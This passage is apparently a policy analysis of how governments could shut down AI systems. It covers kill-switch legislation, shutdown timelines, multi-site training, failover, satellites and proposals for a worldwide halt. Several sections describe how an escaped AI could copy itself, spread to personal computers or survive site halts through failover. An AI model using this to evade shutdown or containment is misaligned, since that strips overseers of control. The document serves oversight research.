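The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped cause a security or operational failure in important computer systems, and that this posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services or severe harm to human life. This test was stricter than the American bill's, but it would have allowed the minister to act before a catastrophe occurred.

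The regulations would have required operators of AI data centers to install the equipment needed to comply with a shutdown order. Operators would also have had to hold exercises, provide secure communication channels and, before restarting, complete an incident report and any fixes. If an operator failed to meet these requirements, the regulations could have let officials close the premises or turn off the systems themselves.

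The amendment would also have required planning and licensing authorities to consider government guidance on using their own powers to help. Before approving a site, a council could perhaps have asked the developer to show how its generators and grid supply would shut down. This requirement would have been similar to the shutdown condition that American utilities probably can't add to their connection agreements without new legislation.

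The amendment applied only to AI that a data center made available to many people in Britain or to providers of essential services, so it might not have covered a private agent like the one in the Brown scenario. The Commons had not considered it by June 3, 2026, and the government later rejected a successor in the House of Lords. The bill's existing power to have facilities disabled can still be used only if there is a threat to the operator's own systems.

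| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's order | British amendment NC12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could order a stop | Secretary of Homeland Security | Nobody | Secretary of State |
| What would stop | An AI system, or some users' access to it | Frontier models, if the state adopts a switch | A data center, or an AI system in it |
| Trigger | An incident that has occurred | None yet | Reasonable belief in an AI emergency with catastrophic risk |
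| Review | The department, then a federal appeals court | None yet | Report to Parliament within seven days; High Court review of enforcement action |
| Physical requirements | None for power or buildings | None | Shutdown equipment, secure channels and exercises |
| Status in December 2026 | In a House committee | Recommendations were due November 16 | Not adopted; the government rejected a successor |

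### Do the proposals neglect how to carry out a shutdown?

Colgan and colleagues are only partly right that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop an AI system and neglect how anyone would do it. Kean's bill and the California order concern the shutdown switch itself, and the order does not name anyone to use it. The AI Kill Switch Act covers both the decision and the software, and it requires the government to check that a shutdown has happened.

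The criticism is much stronger on the physical steps. No provision of the AI Kill Switch Act mentions breakers, generators, batteries or landlords. The department could inspect a data center after an order, but it could not require the owner to label the circuits or practice a shutdown beforehand. If the software switch failed, perhaps because the AI system had interfered with it, officials would have to rely on existing laws.

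Sobel's amendment is the clearest exception, although Colgan and colleagues were writing about American law. But it left the details of the equipment to later regulations, which would have had to specify whether a shutdown must include backup power and how quickly it must work.

### From detection to stopped chips

The table gives estimates of how long a halt would take in a case like the Brown scenario, measured from when someone first notices the problem. It compares three routes: a cooperative firm that shuts down its own servers, a court order to the landlord, and a court order that reaches only the utility.

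| Step | Firm cooperates | Order to landlord | Order to utility only | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the servers and who controls them | 1 hour | 6 hours | 6 hours | Guess |
| Agree that the system is out of control | 1 hour | 12 hours | 12 hours | Mostly a guess |
| Get a legal order | Not needed | 24 hours | 24 hours | Some evidence |
| Deliver the order | Not needed | 2 hours | 1 hour | Guess |
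| Stop the servers | 30 minutes | 90 minutes | 48 hours | Some evidence |
| Total | 2.5 hours | 45.5 hours | 91 hours | |

The evidence is strongest for the last step. The 90 minutes for the landlord is how long it took to make the Strasbourg site electrically safe, and the 48 hours for the utility is how long a site's diesel typically lasts without deliveries. The half hour for a cooperative firm assumes that its staff know which servers to stop.

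The Energy Department's same-day order for Texas in January 2026 is close to a best case for speed, because the grid operator had asked for it. When a company resists, as in the Apple dispute, an order can take much longer to have any effect.

The only evidence on how long the decision to shut down takes comes from emergencies that everyone could see. In Strasbourg, 23 minutes passed between the fire alarm and the order to cut the power. In Daejeon, the burning server room stayed powered for almost three hours. With an AI system, there may be no visible sign of danger and no agreed threshold for an emergency, so 12 hours could easily be too optimistic.

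A law like the AI Kill Switch Act could shorten the legal step. If that step took one hour instead of 24, the landlord route would fall to 22.5 hours, about half the original time. The utility route would fall only to 68 hours, because most of it is spent waiting for the generators to run out of fuel. A law that also required the owner to stop the generators would shorten the utility route far more.

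These totals leave out the time before anyone notices a problem. California's order refers to AI agents that hacked other companies, in some cases "undetected for months". If the agent in the Brown scenario ran for three weeks before its victims raised the alarm, those 504 hours would be about 11 times as long as the whole landlord route. In that case, detecting the agent sooner would prevent more harm than speeding up the court process.

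AI companies are trying to make the fastest shutdowns happen without human involvement. OpenAI plans an autonomous shutdown system that includes an AI security guard to monitor other AI systems, according to Axios. This could cut the time needed to shut down AI on OpenAI's own servers from hours to seconds, but it would not stop a licensed copy running on someone else's servers. A false alarm would also shut down the service just as quickly.

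### Abuse, disruption and systems out of reach

Anyone who can shut down AI also has power over the companies that make it and everyone who depends on them. Frazier (2026) warns in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it is still "dangerously unclear" who would use an AI kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act is fairly clear about the first two, but it defines loss of control so broadly that an administration could use the definition as a pretext to punish a company it disliked.

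The bill's appeal process would give companies limited protection. A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to suspend the order, but after a week offline it might already have lost many of its customers.

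An expiry date would help because the government would have to justify each extension of the halt. Australia's emergency authorizations last no more than 20 days. Sobel's amendment would have required a report to Parliament within seven days, followed by a debate. It would also have allowed the High Court to order compensation after enforcement action. The American bill requires a report to Congress but sets no deadline.

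Even a justified order could harm customers. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* raises concerns about business continuity. A hospital that used a model to summarize patient records could switch to an earlier version if the developer still ran one, but software built for the newer model might not work properly with the older one. The bill requires the department to consider backup systems and the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules, but doesn't guarantee customers any warning before a shutdown.

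Some critics think a mandatory switch would be more dangerous than having none, as the Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues. Intruders could exploit a switch, but AI companies already need ways to turn off their own models, so the added risk depends mainly on whether the law creates a new remote connection for the government. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the department would send an order to the company, whose staff would carry it out.

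Supporters reply that a reliable shutdown could help the industry. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, compares it to the brakes that allow people to drive fast. He thinks developers who can stop their agents will more easily win customers for high-stakes work. This is plausible for a bank or hospital choosing a supplier, but only if customers can tell whether the shutdown works.

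An American order would have little effect on systems abroad. The department could investigate there only where the law allowed it, and a foreign company with no American staff or assets could ignore its fines. A strict American rule might move some dangerous work to countries without one, although most AI compute is still in the United States.

The bill also leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Rep. Ted Lieu has acknowledged this and called it "a difficult problem" in remarks published by his office. Even if a developer withdraws a model from its own servers, it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

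## What if the same AI runs at many sites?

Shutting down a data center stops only the copies of a model that run inside it. Shutting down a whole campus stops a training run that uses only that campus. But a chatbot can keep running in a data center in another state, and someone abroad may be running a copy that the developer no longer controls.

### How much hardware one copy needs

One copy of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, takes up only a small part of a data center. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. It scored 67.5 on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, compared with 73 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so it was not far behind the leading American models of mid-2026.

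The model's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to the cloud company Lambda. To run at a useful speed, a copy needs enough chips to hold all the weights in memory. Nvidia says a server with eight of its B300 chips has 2.3 terabytes of memory and draws 14.5 kilowatts. The weights would fit on one such server, with about 0.7 terabytes left for requests in progress.

Eight chips is close to the practical minimum. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a guide from a software project for running models, specifies at least eight chips of a similar type, and several servers under heavy use. Lambda ran one copy on 16 chips. Nvidia's *Kimi K3* describes setups with 16 to 32 chips, with 32 for the older H200.

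The table compares these setups with Stargate Abilene, one of the largest AI campuses, which has about 824 megawatts of IT power according to Epoch AI.

| Setup for one copy | Server power | Copies that Abilene's power could run |
|---|---|---|
| 8 B300 chips | 14.5 kilowatts | 57,000 |
| 16 B300 chips | 29 kilowatts | 28,000 |
| 32 H200 chips | About 41 kilowatts | 20,000 |

Comparing chips instead of power gives a similar answer. Sixteen B300s can do about as much arithmetic as 36 H100s, and Abilene has the equivalent of 1,019,000 H100s, enough for about 28,000 copies.

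A company with millions of users needs thousands of copies, because each copy can handle only a limited number of requests at a time. But a single copy is enough to keep an AI agent working. A one-megawatt data center, the smallest that Britain's cyber security bill would cover, could run 34 copies, each on 16 chips.

### Training on a single campus

Frontier training is much easier to stop because it needs so many chips at once. If a run uses only one campus, halting that campus ends the run.

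The developer could move its last checkpoint to another campus and continue training there, but few campuses are large enough. Suppose a training run at Colossus 2 had 100 days left when officials halted the site. Stargate Abilene has about 70 percent as much computing capacity, so the rest of the run would take about 145 days there. All other work at Abilene would also have to stop, and the developer might have to adapt its software to different chips. To keep the run stopped, officials would therefore have to halt the site and order the developer not to resume the run anywhere.

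### Training across linked campuses

Some developers already train one model at several sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples, although the distances between the data centers used are not public. It predicts that power shortages will make the practice more common.

The usual method is called data parallelism. Each site holds a full copy of the model and trains it on a different share of the data. The sites then combine the changes they calculated, update their copies to match, and start the next round.

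Splitting a model's training between distant sites can slow it only slightly. Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 chips, half of them near Chicago and half about 1,000 kilometers away in Ashburn, Virginia. Together, the two sites were more than 96 percent as efficient as a single site with the same number of chips.

Microsoft is now doing this on a much larger scale. According to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*, it has connected its Fairwater campuses in Atlanta and Wisconsin, which are about 700 miles apart. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* explains that the campuses can work on a single training job over dedicated fiber-optic cables, and that the company plans to add more sites. Microsoft spread the work because of where land and power were available.

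Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run split among 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. In each round, the sites would compute for about five seconds and exchange results in less than a quarter of a second. A 100-day run would take at most five days longer than on one campus, and the network would add less than 1 percent to the cost of building the data centers.

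Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses where they can get enough power, because each added link between sites can fail and each site needs its own permits. But if a government refused permission for a giant campus, the developer might simply build several smaller ones.

### What happens when one linked site stops

The effect of halting one site depends on how closely the sites must synchronize their work. In ordinary data parallelism, a delay anywhere leaves all the other chips idle, according to Microsoft's Mark Russinovich. If officials halted the Atlanta campus during a training run shared with Wisconsin, the Wisconsin chips would probably stall within seconds. Engineers could then restart the run from a checkpoint on the Wisconsin chips alone, but it would be slower.

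Newer methods avoid the stall. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that divides the chips into "islands". Each island trains by itself and shares its results only occasionally, without making the others wait. Google DeepMind used the system to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

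The researchers also switched off hardware on purpose. Training continued after they removed entire islands, and the islands rejoined when they came back. In simulations with frequent hardware failures, the system spent 88 percent of its time on useful training, compared with 27 percent for the ordinary method. The trained models performed almost equally well on standard tests, averaging 64.1 and 64.4 percent.

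*Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026), an academic experiment, tested what happens when whole sites leave a training run. It trained a small model on three supercomputers, whose schedulers grant and withdraw machine time. Sites left four times. The system took back 1.2 percent of the data blocks it had handed out, and it didn't lose any blocks or use any twice.

Splitting the work made the finished model worse. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, was 34.7, compared with 28.2 for a model trained in one place. The paper describes the value of training across sites as "operational rather than competitive" for now. Neither experiment was close to the size of a frontier run, so it is unclear how well a frontier run would survive the loss of a campus.

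If these methods work at that size, halting one campus will only slow a run down. Suppose four equal campuses share a run with 30 days left. Halting one would extend the remaining time to 40 days, and halting three would extend it to 120.

The sites in such a run will often have the same owner, which makes them easier to stop together. Microsoft could cancel a joint job at both Fairwater campuses with a few commands, while the governor of Georgia could at most force the company to finish the job in Wisconsin. An order to the company would therefore be more effective than an order to close a single site.

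### When a service moves to another region

Developers run popular models in several regions so that a local failure doesn't disconnect users. According to Vox, Claude and ChatGPT run across multiple data centers.

Software in front of the servers sends each request to a region with room for it, and checks every few seconds that the servers there are still responding. If they stop, it sends new requests to other regions, a process engineers call failover. Users may see an error or have to repeat their last question.

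Failover works only if the other regions have spare capacity. If three equal regions are each 60 percent busy and one stops, the other two can take over its work and will each be 90 percent busy. If all three were 80 percent busy, the remaining two would need 120 percent of their capacity, so the company would have to turn some requests away or answer them more slowly. Many companies also use software that automatically starts extra copies of a model when demand rises, so halting one building could cause new copies to start in another.

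AI agents can survive a local halt in the same way. An agent usually consists of a model and a separate program that stores the agent's instructions, files and passwords and sends requests to the model. The program may run on an ordinary server in a different building from the model. If the model stops responding in one region, the program can resend its request to a copy elsewhere.

The developer can easily stop a service like this remotely, by blocking the agent's account or withdrawing the model from every region at once. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 went offline this way after the Commerce Department used an export law against them. But if the developer's controls have failed, officials need a list of every region where the model runs and have to halt them all at nearly the same time, because each region they miss will take on some of the work of those they stop.

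### Copies outside the developer's control

Developers have good reasons to store a model's weights in several places. Every region that runs the model needs its own copy, and a backup protects the developer from losing months of training in a fire. Copying 1.56 terabytes of weights at 10 gigabits per second takes about 21 minutes.

Other companies may also hold the weights, because they licensed the model or the developer released it publicly. To stop an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, officials would have to find everyone running a copy and persuade or order each of them to stop.

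An unauthorized copy is even harder to find, because whoever is running it has a reason to hide it. A thief or a dishonest employee might take the weights, or an AI system that had escaped human control might copy itself. In the best case Barnett and colleagues describe, the system has reached only a few data centers that officials can easily find and shut off. In the worst, many copies are running on personal computers, and tracking them down may be "effectively impossible".

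The largest models are less likely to spread that far, since Kimi K3 needs a server that few people have at home. Anyone who wanted to run it without permission would probably have to rent chips from a cloud company. Barnett and colleagues therefore suggest that cloud companies check their customers' identities thoroughly. They propose similar checks for online banks and job platforms, where an escaped system might try to earn and spend money. These checks would do much less to contain smaller models, which fit on a good desktop computer.

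If the copy is abroad, the host government has to agree that there is an emergency and that the copy is the cause. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They needed reliable evidence of who or what was behind the attack before they could shape an international response. A government that suspected the United States of running the agents would be very unlikely to shut down its own data centers on American advice.

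### Data centers in orbit

A satellite is the hardest site to visit, and several companies want to put AI chips in orbit, where solar panels can supply power almost all the time. By early 2026, they had tested small amounts of hardware. A Chinese project launched 12 computing satellites in May 2025. In November 2025, the American startup Starcloud launched a satellite with one H100 chip, which it used to run a small Google model and train a very small model. Google planned to launch two test satellites with its own AI chips by early 2027.

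In January 2026, SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American satellites' use of radio, for permission to operate up to a million satellites as an orbital data center.

Starcloud's first satellite could not run Kimi K3, because its H100 can hold only about a twentieth of the model in memory. A larger satellite could run it. Producing 29 kilowatts in full sunlight would take about 70 square meters of solar panels that convert 30 percent of the light into electricity, and the International Space Station already generates more power than that. The satellite would also need large radiators, because in a vacuum it can lose heat only by radiation. A gigawatt would take about 2.5 square kilometers of panels, so a training campus in orbit is much further off than a single running copy.

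No utility or fire department could cut the power to such a satellite. The operator could switch off the chips by sending a command from a ground station. A satellite in low orbit passes over any one station for only about ten minutes at a time, so a quick halt would need several stations or a relay through other satellites.

Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, governments have to authorize and supervise their companies' activities in space, and the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it. The United States could therefore order SpaceX to stop an American satellite wherever it was flying, and China would have the same authority over a Chinese one.

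International radio rules also require satellites to be able to stop transmitting on command. This would help isolate an AI system, but its chips would keep computing, and the rules do not cover the laser links that many new satellites use to exchange data.

If the operator lost control of the satellite, nobody could go there and open a breaker. A regulator could require a timer that switches off the AI chips unless the operator renews its permission every few hours. The timer would work on the same principle as an expiring chip license, and the regulator would have to require it before launch.

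### What a worldwide halt would take

Some researchers want governments to prepare for a halt that covers every country. The fullest account comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that considers human extinction a likely result of the current course of AI development. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) uses the term "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional means of stopping dangerous AI work on demand. Governments could build it now and use it later for a global moratorium, which might last decades, until researchers had good reason to think AI development could safely continue.

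To halt an AI that runs at many sites, governments would have to know where the world's AI chips are, be able to monitor the data centers that hold them, and agree on what to stop. Barnett and colleagues rated how ready the technology is for many of the measures involved.

| Purpose | Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Finding chips | Tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors | High |
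| Finding chips | Moving AI chips into a small number of registered data centers | Medium |
| Monitoring use | Continuous government oversight of data centers | High |
| Monitoring use | Controls at the data center, such as switches or limits on links | High |
| Monitoring use | Software that monitors or restricts AI work | Low |
| Monitoring use | Monitoring or restricting consumer computers | Low |
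| Limiting new chips | Shutting down chip factories in a way other states can verify | High |
| Limiting copies | Stopping the open release of the most capable models | High |
| Limiting copies | Protecting model weights from theft | Medium |

A high rating means only that there is no technical obstacle. For example, inspectors could start visiting data centers tomorrow if governments let them in. The ratings are low where a halt would have to include ordinary computers.

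Getting states to agree is the biggest obstacle. A country that halted its own training while a rival continued could fall behind, so each would want proof that the other had stopped. Much of the design for an international halt is also missing. Barnett and Scher's agenda lists about 400 open questions, including how extensive and how fast the halt would need to be.

Barnett and colleagues also describe a simpler agreement that would stop the production of new AI chips. A few dozen factories make the most advanced chips, and rival states could use satellite images and measurements of electricity use to check that these factories were closed. Chips already in data centers would keep running, so the agreement would limit future training without stopping any existing model.

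Barnett and Scher compare their plan, the Off Switch and moratorium, with three alternatives: a US government project to build advanced AI first, light regulation much like today's, and a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage one another's projects. They rate their plan as low risk for loss of control, misuse and war, and each alternative as high risk for at least one of these. These ratings are the judgments of two researchers who favor a moratorium, though they also see a medium risk that their plan would lock in bad conditions, such as a lasting authoritarian regime.

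### RAND's assessment of the last resorts

If governments had no such system and a dangerous AI had already spread around the world, only drastic options would be left. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a preliminary assessment for RAND, examines three: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and specialized AI sent to fight the rogue system. It found none of them reliable, according to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025). All three came with great uncertainty, severe obstacles and catastrophic harm to everyone else.

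These findings are a strong reason to act early. Barnett and colleagues think it is technically fairly straightforward to shut down an AI system that is still confined to data centers, but they are unsure whether anyone could shut down one that had spread to personal computers.

### Would a partial halt be worth it?

Many experts doubt that governments will agree even on steps much smaller than a worldwide halt. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* surveyed 24 American specialists in early 2025 on 11 kinds of measures. The specialists were not optimistic that most were feasible or desirable, and they grew more skeptical over three rounds of questions. A worldwide halt would be far harder, because a single country with enough chips could defeat it by refusing to join.

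Others fear that a halt would be dangerous even if it worked. An authority that could stop AI everywhere would have enormous power over the world economy, and it would be hard to resist if it were captured or made a mistake. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would be a "significant expansion of international governmental authority" and would delay some of AI's benefits, but they argue that waiting until dangerous systems were in use would force governments to intrude much more. Frelinger and Mueller would rather make the United States more resilient to whatever effects advanced AI has than slow AI progress.

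Supporters can reply that a halt doesn't have to reach every chip to be useful, and for frontier training the evidence supports them. If governments halted the large campuses, a group could still try to train a model by pooling thousands of scattered computers over the internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest such projects had used about a thousandth as much compute as the leading models. Their compute was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier, and would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts they will, because volunteers and small companies would struggle to gather enough chips.

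That gap could give governments several years to improve their oversight. It may be shorter, because training methods are improving and developers need fewer chips each year to train an equally capable model. Epoch AI also points out that rules enforced through large data centers can't reach models small enough to train over the internet.

A partial halt gives officials much less time when the model already exists. If they stopped 90 percent of an escaped system's copies and the remaining copies doubled every day, the system would return to its former size in a little over three days. That might be long enough to change stolen passwords, warn hospitals and get cloud companies to check their newest customers. If those checks slowed each doubling to a week, officials would have more than three weeks to find the remaining copies.
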